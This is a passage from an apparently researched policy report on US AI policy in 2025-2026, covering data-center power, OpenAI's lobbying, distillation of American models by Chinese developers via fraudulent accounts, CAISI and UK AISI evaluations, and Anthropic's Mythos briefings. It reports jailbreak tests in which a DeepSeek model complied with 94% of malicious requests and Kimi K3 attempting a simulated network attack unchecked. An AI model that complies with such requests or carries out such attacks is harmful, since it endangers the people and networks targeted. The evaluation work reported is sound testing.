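Solar panels and wind turbines run only part of the time. In 2025 they made up 47.3% of China's capacity but produced 22% of its electricity, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). A gigawatt of wind or solar therefore produced about a third as much as a gigawatt of anything else. Chinese generation rose 4.6% in 2024, according to Enerdata, an average increase of about 47 gigawatts, far less than the 429 gigawatts of capacity added. Part-time running explains only some of the difference. Plants that opened late in the year also had little time to generate electricity, and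 China's thermal plants ran for fewer hours.

The objection doesn't change the comparison much, because the US is also building mostly solar panels and batteries. China added 109 gigawatts in 2025 excluding solar and wind, while the US added about 11 excluding solar and batteries but including wind. That is about ten to one, the same ratio as for the totals. Electrek (2026) calculated that American fossil and nuclear capacity together grew by less than one gigawatt after subtracting plant closures.

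China is indeed building far more power capacity than the US, but what this means for AI is less clear. China has about four times as many people and a vast manufacturing sector, so most of its new power has nothing to do with data centers. Developers also need chips, and Lehane had told Fox Business that America was ahead on those. He didn't make the best argument for treating the electricity gap as a security problem, which is that cheap electricity helps a country with worse chips, because those chips use more power for the same work.

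His target would not close the gap either. If the US had added 100 gigawatts in 2025, it would still have added 443 gigawatts less. According to EIA, American developers already planned to add 86 gigawatts in 2026 without any such target, 93% of it solar, batteries and wind. Such plans can fall short, though. EIA had expected 63 gigawatts in 2025, ten more than the country added.

Lehane wrote that the 100 gigawatts would cover ordinary demand, the replacement of old plants and AI, but he didn't say how much AI needed. He said that Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, had nearly seven gigawatts planned and a commitment to reach ten. Ten gigawatts is a tenth of one year's target, though the share would be somewhat larger in practice because data centers run day and night, while solar panels generate power only in daylight.

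Data centers asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. That is over a third of US generating capacity. Many of those projects will never be built, because developers often apply in several places before choosing one. The governor temporarily banned new data centers while the state audited the applications.

The figures best support Lehane's requests to clear bottlenecks. He pointed out that some grid equipment took more than two years to arrive and that one Midwestern transmission line had taken 13 years to complete. He also proposed connecting data centers sooner if they agreed to cut their consumption when the grid was under strain. This would cost taxpayers little and make better use of existing power plants. The idea wasn't new in Washington. The Energy Department had recommended standard rules for connecting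 large users the week before, and Lehane welcomed the recommendation in his letter.

Lehane also asked Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers. A shortage of electricity is an odd reason for this, because making data centers cheaper would lead to more of them competing for the same power. Extending the credit to transformers, which he also wanted, would do more to ease the shortage.

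### Permits without the China argument

On November 20, just over three weeks after Lehane's letter, *Support for H.R. 4776* (Park, 2025) urged the House Natural Resources Committee to advance the SPEED Act, a bill to shorten federal environmental reviews. The bill would clarify which projects need a review, reduce duplicate federal and state work and set clearer timelines. Park did not mention China or national security. Park wrote that for companies like OpenAI, which were investing in data centers, "a more efficient and predictable permitting process is essential".

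OpenAI had endorsed the same bill in September in *Electrons Are Destiny*, which warned that slow permits could make America lose "the race for global AI leadership". The company evidently thought its commercial interest and the jobs it promised were enough to make its case to this committee without appealing to the race.

The House passed the bill 221 to 196 on December 18, according to Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025). The vote came after Park's letter, but the bill already had sponsors from both parties and was a priority for industry generally, so OpenAI probably made little difference. The bill was still pending in the Senate in 2026, California Insider reported.

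Environmental groups opposed it, saying the claim that federal reviews were the main cause of permitting delays was a "persistent myth," according to Latitude Media. Lehane did not blame federal reviews alone in his October letter or his March submission, which gives the groups' argument some support.

### The dispute over loan guarantees

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay a lender if the borrower can't. Guarantees are tempting because the government pays nothing upfront, but taxpayers cover the losses if the borrower defaults. If the government guarantees $10 billion of loans to a company with a 10% chance of failing, and lenders would lose half their money if it failed, the guarantee costs taxpayers $500 million on average. The company pays less interest from the start and keeps the profits if it succeeds.

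In *Electrons Are Destiny*, OpenAI supported guarantees to help AI companies "confidently purchase US-made chips at scale". The security argument was that most advanced chips come from East Asia, where a war or blockade could cut off the supply. American factories would be safer, but investors will fund them only if they expect customers. Guarantees would help AI companies commit to buying the chips.

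On November 5, 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested in an interview that the government could "backstop" the financing of AI infrastructure. She said this would "really drop the cost of the financing", according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), and cited the uncertain lifespan of AI data centers as a reason it was needed. She withdrew the suggestion after fierce criticism.

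Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters", as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure*. He said the company had discussed guarantees for American chip factories but had not formally applied for any, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip plants, not data centers* (2025). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already ruled out a federal bailout, according to techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*.

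Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on January 28 and accused the company of "laying the groundwork for government guarantees" for the whole industry. She wrote that OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years while its sales were running at $20 billion a year. Warren accepted that loan guarantees and tax credits could be useful, but she objected that the public would carry the risk while executives and investors kept the gains.

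Warren estimated that OpenAI's commitments exceeded its expected revenue by as much as $300 billion. Her estimate is rough because it counts revenue from 2028 to 2033 but leaves out the $90 billion that, according to her letter, OpenAI expected in 2026 and 2027. Including that revenue would cut the gap to about $210 billion, but including salaries and other costs, which she also left out, would widen it.

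Warren put the tax credit Lehane had asked for at 35% of what a company invests. OpenAI expected Stargate to involve over $400 billion of investment in three years, so if all of that qualified, the credit would come to over $140 billion. The real figure would surely be lower, and some of the money would go to partners that own the sites.

Altman had answered part of Warren's objection in November by writing that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on and the economy would be fine. TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on loan guarantee controversy* reports that he also said the company's public submission was about domestic supply chains and manufacturing. Warren replied that Altman had turned down guarantees only for OpenAI's own data centers, and that OpenAI would also benefit from guarantees for the industry.

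Warren had a point, because *Electrons Are Destiny* proposed guarantees for AI companies buying chips, and OpenAI would put those chips in its data centers. Altman's denial is consistent with that proposal only if "datacenters" means the buildings without the computers inside. The October letter does match his account, since it asked for guarantees for manufacturers. Warren's suspicion of a planned bailout also goes beyond the documents. OpenAI asked for cheaper finance to build more, and none of its letters asked the government to rescue it if it failed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that White House officials had indicated they were not considering guarantees for AI infrastructure.

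### Buying capacity for the government's own use

In the same November post, Altman suggested that governments might build and own AI infrastructure. According to LexisNexis, he wrote that the "upside" should then go to the government.

If an agency buys computing power for its own work, it gets the use of the machines, and the main questions are whether it needs them and whether the price is fair. If the government instead subsidizes a company's data center, the company owns it and decides what to run on it. Taxpayers then get something for their money only if the company builds more than it otherwise would have and the country benefits.

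Some deals are part purchase and part subsidy. A company with a long government contract can borrow more cheaply, so an agency that commits to more computing capacity than it needs is in effect subsidizing the company. Lehane's October letter proposed something of this kind, called "Classified Stargate". Private investors and the government would together set up secure data centers for defense and intelligence work, because the agencies' classified networks were short of AI chips.

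In a May 26, 2026 letter, Lehane (2026) asked the four leaders of the House and Senate to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff that would let the government run the most advanced models. He wrote that AI's cyber abilities had jumped sharply from one generation of models to the next, and that new computing capacity took much longer to build than new models did. He didn't specify a cost, a number of chips or an amount of power, and left Congress and the administration to work out how to secure the supply.

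His best evidence was Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Because the laboratory already had the machine, its researchers could run OpenAI's o3 model securely for national security work once the model became available. The example shows the value of having computers ready, but not how many the government needs or that they should run OpenAI's models.

### Can a government store computing power?

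Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of crude oil, but conceded there were "distinctions". Congress authorized the reserve after the oil embargoes of the 1970s, according to GAO's *Unified Plan for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). In both cases the government would pay in peacetime for something it might not be able to get quickly in a crisis. Chips also come largely from one part of the world, as oil did for many importers in the 1970s.

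Oil that the government bought in the 1980s can stay underground until someone needs it, but a chip in a warehouse loses much of its value within a few years because Nvidia releases a new one roughly every year. When arguing for the backstop, Friar had similarly said that nobody knew how long an AI data center would stay useful. If a government bought $9 billion of equipment and had to replace it every five years, replacements would cost an average of $1.8 billion a year, before electricity.

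Lehane did write that the capacity should be "refreshable", which partly admits this. That also makes the proposal less like a reserve than like a fleet of aircraft, which the government uses every day and replaces as they age. The capacity may well be worth having, but Congress would need to know its running costs, which the comparison with oil makes easy to overlook.

Strategic compute and a strategic oil reserve also differ in who benefits. In an emergency, the government can release oil to the market, where any refinery able to process it can buy it. Strategic compute would run the most advanced models, which only a few companies make, so each round of new chips would also help those companies sell to the government.

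The petroleum comparison worked better in October, when Lehane used it to propose a reserve of copper, aluminum, rare earths and raw semiconductor materials, because materials like copper don't become obsolete.

### The $9 billion for intelligence agencies

Four days before Lehane wrote to the congressional leaders, the New York Times reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips for the intelligence agencies, in a story the Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Part of the money was for data centers that could run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need a lot of power and liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, but the administration was also moving $800 million from elsewhere to get computing power sooner.

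Lehane cited the story in his letter, so the letter can't have caused the decision. He was asking Congress for more than "a one time funding request". His October letter is more likely to have influenced the decision, because it warned of the shortage seven months before the approval became public, but that is still weak evidence. The agencies could see that they were short of chips, and officials told the Times that past budgets had not set aside enough for the new facilities. Classified Stargate would also have relied partly on private capital, while the $9 billion is public money.

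The need for newer chips looks real. The CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not use or test the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions required Grace Blackwell chips. Anthropic's Mythos could run on the previous generation of chips, and the White House had let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. OpenAI had no agreement with the NSA. The shortage of Grace Blackwell chips was therefore a security problem for the agencies and a sales problem for OpenAI, and hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic.

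Amazon, whose cloud runs most of the agencies' classified AI models, had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government services the year before. At least one company was therefore willing to spend large sums of its own money in the hope of selling capacity to the government later. The agencies would still have to wait, because classified data centers are physically separate from commercial ones, and companies can't quickly convert commercial centers to classified use.

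The public may never learn whether Congress agreed to the $9 billion. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) gives the administration's total request for national intelligence, $81.9 billion, and puts the detailed sums in a classified annex. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) shows that the defense bill, which also funds the intelligence agencies, was still a committee draft in mid-November.

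## Reports on Chinese rivals and independent tests of them

Developers justified many of their requests by saying that Chinese companies were close behind. In February 2026, two developers told the US government that the Chinese companies were keeping up partly by copying American models.

### OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China and accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to the Taipei Times. The company said DeepSeek was using distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" AI model, keeps the useful answers and trains a "student" model on them. This often costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI restricts customers from using its models' outputs to build competing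 ones.

OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access limits, and the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. In its letter, which Mahmood (2026) quotes in the testimony *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, OpenAI said it had also seen signs of distillation by "several major Chinese LLM providers" and some university laboratories.

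OpenAI has records of which accounts used its models, what they asked and what the models answered, but it can't see what DeepSeek did with the answers. The records are direct evidence of unauthorized use, if OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, but only indirect evidence that DeepSeek trained a model on the answers. Outsiders can't check either point without the records.

One piece of public evidence is that V3, the model underlying R1, often identified itself as ChatGPT. Distillation would be expected to produce this behavior, but a model could also pick it up from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the web. DeepSeek's researchers gave a similar explanation in 2025, telling referees for the journal Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had absorbed AI-written text from the web.

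The evidence against Chinese developers in general is stronger, because some researchers described using US models to train Chinese ones in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for a story AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turning them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 to help train smaller models. Neither paper involved DeepSeek. The university used thousands of examples, while Anthropic would soon allege millions of exchanges.

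John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, responded to OpenAI's letter the same day by saying, "this is part of the CCP's playbook: steal, copy, and kill". In April 2025 his committee had already called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek used unlawful distillation to create R1. OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release, so its earlier warnings may have helped the committee reach that view.

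OpenAI asked only that the government work with industry on "norms and best practices on distillation defenses", which would be sensible even if DeepSeek had gained little from distilling OpenAI's models. It also had a commercial reason to complain, because DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription.

### Anthropic's figures

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

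| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | Reasoning and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 20% | Coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | almost 80% | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies "with high confidence", based on network addresses and account data. It said that other American companies had seen the same actors in some cases. Its most detailed evidence concerns MiniMax. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and found that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The switch alone would prove little, because ordinary customers also switch to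 better models.

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone", but it published totals and conclusions, which nobody else can verify without the underlying records. It also could not say how many of the 16 million answers ended up in a Chinese model's training data.

Google published its own warning about distillation on the day of OpenAI's letter. Mahmood told the House committee that Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models, but he gave no figures for either.

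### How the accusations reached the White House

Mahmood testified before Moolenaar's committee on April 16. He works on AI at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Much of his evidence on recent distillation came from OpenAI's letter and Anthropic's post, so his testimony brought the companies' claims to a wider audience but added little independent support.

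He also went further than the companies, saying that Chinese AI development was "largely founded on" distillation, but he then conceded that it was "hard to estimate" how much distillation was speeding it up. His main argument for the stronger claim was that Chinese models had stayed a few months behind American ones so consistently that independent work was unlikely to explain it. But the gap has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Rivals who read the same published research but have fewer chips might also lag behind without copying anyone's outputs.

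At about the same time, a House committee published an investigation that did not rely solely on the developers. It found Chinese vendors openly selling access to American models, and the top listings for Claude showed 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. This is good evidence of a large unauthorized market, though many of the buyers may simply have wanted to use Claude.

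On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" in February and counted about 24,000 accounts. The overlap is decent evidence that Kratsios drew on Anthropic's report, although officials may have had their own intelligence.

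Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defenses and work with them on best practices. These promises were close to what OpenAI had requested. He also said the administration would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of the steps that ASIS International listed concerned chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee also advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would authorize sanctions, according to the legal analysis *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026). In July, Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

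Anthropic then used distillation to argue for tighter export controls. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum on July 15 that the US had a lead of six to nine months. Without distillation, he said, the US could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Chhabra also said Anthropic was closing "millions of accounts per week" that facilitated distillation. That figure isn't comparable with the February count, which covered only accounts that Anthropic had tied to three companies.

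Moonshot released Kimi K3, its most capable model, the next day. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built models on "theft", and said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that on July 22 Kratsios accused Moonshot of building a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model.

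In September US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive distillation. China warned of "countermeasures" if America tried to constrain its models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

The government acted more slowly than its language suggested. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October it had not put any Chinese open-model developer on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign organizations. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the House bill.

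On November 16, Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. This was closer to what Chhabra wanted, but it is weak evidence that the Aspen appeal worked. Congress was already preparing chip legislation when Chhabra spoke, and Anthropic had wanted tighter controls since at least March 2025. In the meantime, President Trump had moved to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200.

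### Is distillation theft?

Officials and think tanks often called distillation theft. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief by the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, did so the day after OpenAI's letter.

Sokhansanj argued that the word doesn't fit. A distiller gets a model's answers but not its code or weights. Copyright generally doesn't protect text that an AI wrote without substantial human authorship, and the answers are hard to call trade secrets because any customer can see similar ones. However, using false identities to regain access after being shut out might break the main American law against computer hacking.

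American companies distill each other's models too. Musk testified in his lawsuit against Altman that xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally did this to one another. Fedasiuk, who supports sanctions, wanted them to target industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. "Fraudulent access" describes what Anthropic reported better than "theft" does, and a policy based on that description would be narrower.

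### CAISI's tests

Outsiders can test the abilities of Chinese models much more easily than they can check how developers trained them. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so CAISI, the U.S. government's testing body, can run the models on its own servers.

| Published | Chinese model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind American models, most clearly in software and cyber tasks |
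| December 12, 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1 |
| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind |
| July 8, 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model released six months before it |
| July 23, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Well behind on cyber tasks, the only ones tested |

In its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

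Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In the tables that CAISI published that December, DeepSeek's V3.1 was far behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on hacking but almost level with it on general knowledge. V3.1 scored 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, against GPT-5's 73.5%, and 89.0% on a broad test of knowledge, against GPT-5's 89.8%.

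CAISI found in September 2025 that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

To measure V4 Pro's lag, CAISI (2026) adapted a method that psychologists use to grade exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is then

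p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI reports ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400) ≈ 14), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

CAISI then found that V4 Pro's level was closest to that of GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier.

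DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro matching American models that were only two months old. Most of the six-month disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored 97% on one mathematics exam, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

CAISI's estimate is probably the better guide to overall ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers can't train on the questions in a private test, though outsiders can't inspect them either. CAISI also weighted five subjects equally, so an official who cared mostly about hacking or mathematics would get a different number of months.

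A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released only four months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 21% on a test of building software exploits, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. American models had improved so much at hacking that a four-month lag was a serious disadvantage.

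### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was stronger evidence against a secure American lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) found that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose those benchmarks, but independent rankings were also favorable. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third overall, behind only those two models.

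K3 also passed both of them in a ranking of front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) concluded that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead. Fedasiuk wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

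A week after the release, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published much less impressive cyber results in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits giving full control over what the target runs | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
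| Attempts that completed the attack | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

These results show that K3 had not matched American models at everything. They don't show how far behind it was across all abilities, because the two institutes tested only cyber abilities and based their overall cyber score for K3 on a single benchmark. The institutes also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the public would have found those models less helpful for hacking than the institutes did.

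K3 completed the simulated attack once, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. A model well behind the frontier can therefore still be a security problem, especially once anyone can download it, and defenses against K3 are needed whether China is two months behind or eight.

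The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain the weak cyber results. This is plausible, since a distilled model learns from another model's outputs, and American developers try to stop their public models from helping hackers. Moonshot may also have put less effort into cyber training, and the tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

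### How big is the gap?

| Date | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Seven months on average since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | About eight months | CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| July 8, 2026 | About six months | Calculated from CAISI's match for GLM-5.2 |
| July 15, 2026 | Six to nine months | Chhabra of Anthropic |

Chhabra's estimate fits the independent ones well. He may have been relying on them, in which case he reported them fairly but added no new evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that favors a tougher policy on Chinese AI, gave a wider range of three to 12 months in a report that the Chinese site Huxiu translated as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

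The newest estimate is a forecast from November 27, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as chip limits and action against distillation took effect.

Even good estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI found in May that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. It put the gap at 8 points on its index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models about eight months apart, so the same 8 points can correspond to four months or eight. The comparison isn't strictly between China and America, since American companies also release downloadable models.

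Percentages are a worse measure of the gap between US and Chinese AI, because when two models both approach full marks on a test, the percentage gap shrinks even if one is much better at harder work. V4 Pro, for example, was three points behind GPT-5.5 on a mathematics exam and 34 behind on PortBench. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

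People also have reasons to prefer different estimates of the gap. A small gap makes Chinese state media look good and helps American developers argue that they need government support, while a large one helped Lutnick claim success for the administration.

In March 2025 Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". The claim that the lead was not wide has held up, but whether it was narrowing is less certain. CAISI's May 2026 chart showed American models roughly eight months ahead throughout the period. K3's performance then suggested that the gap had closed sharply in some areas, but one strong model is not enough to establish a trend.

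### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Chhabra also estimated that America could have led by 12 to 18 months without distillation. That would mean distillation had cut the lead in half, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one of several factors. Fedasiuk's view was closer to theirs, as he credited R1's efficiency mainly to DeepSeek's own change in training methods. He expected a crackdown to slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

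Anthropic's own figures are evidence against the stronger view. Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek accounted for under 1% of the exchanges Anthropic reported. Yet DeepSeek is one of China's best developers, and CAISI called its V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then. If copying Claude were the main source of progress, MiniMax, with more than 80 times as many exchanges, would probably have been ahead. This evidence isn't conclusive, because DeepSeek may have made up the difference with answers from OpenAI's models or chosen its questions better.

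Researchers could learn more by training two copies of a model, one with answers from an American model and one without, and comparing them. Sokhansanj wanted CAISI to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous abilities before Congress adopted stronger measures.

Distillation makes Chinese developers look both more threatening and weaker. If it works well, each American advance helps rivals catch up, and spending more to race ahead produces a shorter lead than it seems to. But a developer that relies on another company's model for training answers will find it hard to overtake that company. The Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. The more Chinese progress comes from copying, the weaker the evidence that China is about to take the lead. If DeepSeek trained R1 partly on ChatGPT's answers,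 R1 is a poorer measure of China's independent ability.

Anthropic argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because copying on a large scale also requires advanced chips. This is partly right, since training the student model requires chips. But distillation also saves computing power. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it was attractive because the result of one expensive query could be reused. Tighter chip limits would therefore give Chinese developers another reason to distill.

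Anthropic's argument also makes it hard for any result to count against chip controls. Anthropic can credit the controls if Chinese models fall behind and blame distillation if they catch up. The controls may still be worthwhile, but showing that requires evidence about chips. Anthropic's findings support blocking fraudulent accounts much more directly. That would also put more of the work on Anthropic, whereas chip controls do it little commercial harm because it doesn't sell Claude in China.

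Anthropic introduced new defenses against distillation in October, and the government announced new chip restrictions in November. If Chinese models now fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

Officials had good reason to believe the developers' claims that Chinese companies were training on the outputs of American models and that the American lead was a matter of months. The claims that this training was theft and that it explained most of China's progress were less well supported. Officials mostly had to take Anthropic's word for the number of exchanges and the companies behind them. Congress or CAISI could ask to examine the account records in confidence to check those figures.

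## Private briefings on unreleased models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic put much of what they told officials about China in writing, but they described their own unreleased models mostly in private. The public first learned of many of these briefings from journalists citing unnamed sources. The companies or the White House later confirmed some of the reports.

Both companies told the government about powerful new models in the spring of 2026. By the end of June the government had restricted who could use them.

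### Anthropic's warnings about Mythos

On March 29, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that its unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Fortune had also obtained an unpublished Anthropic post that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities".

In early April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* publicly announced a program to fix software flaws. The company wrote that Mythos had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, but not to the public.

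Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that a co-founder then confirmed the briefing. The prediction about cyberattacks, however, still comes from Axios' unnamed sources. Fortune (2026) also wrote that Anthropic had warned officials early, but it cited Axios, so it is not independent confirmation. Axios did not report any policy request.

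Later reports supported the claim about the model's abilities. Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, called Mythos "a watershed moment for all of us" in May, MeriTalk reported. In June the Associated Press reported that Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a test. It did so within hours, according to Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026). The prediction about attacks is much harder to check because "much more likely" doesn't specify a probability. Even a year without a large attack wouldn't prove it wrong.

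Not every agency could check the claims for itself. Anthropic said it had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. But according to sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA did not have the model, while the National Security Agency (NSA) did.

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk in a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and key officials saw its leaders as "woke doomsters", according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The government still wanted Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a White House meeting on April 17 that both sides confirmed, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026).

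Two weeks later the administration told Anthropic it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organizations, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal sources cited in AI Law Wiki's *White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos* (2026). The expansion would have more than doubled the number of users. If the sources are right, this was the first time Anthropic lost some control over its own product because of the warnings.

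### The executive order on AI and cybersecurity

Anthropic's Mythos model seems to have changed minds in the administration. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that officials who had dismissed AI's security risks for months changed their position after Anthropic announced the model. How much the private briefings contributed is unclear, because the announcement was already public.

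Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. The White House called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

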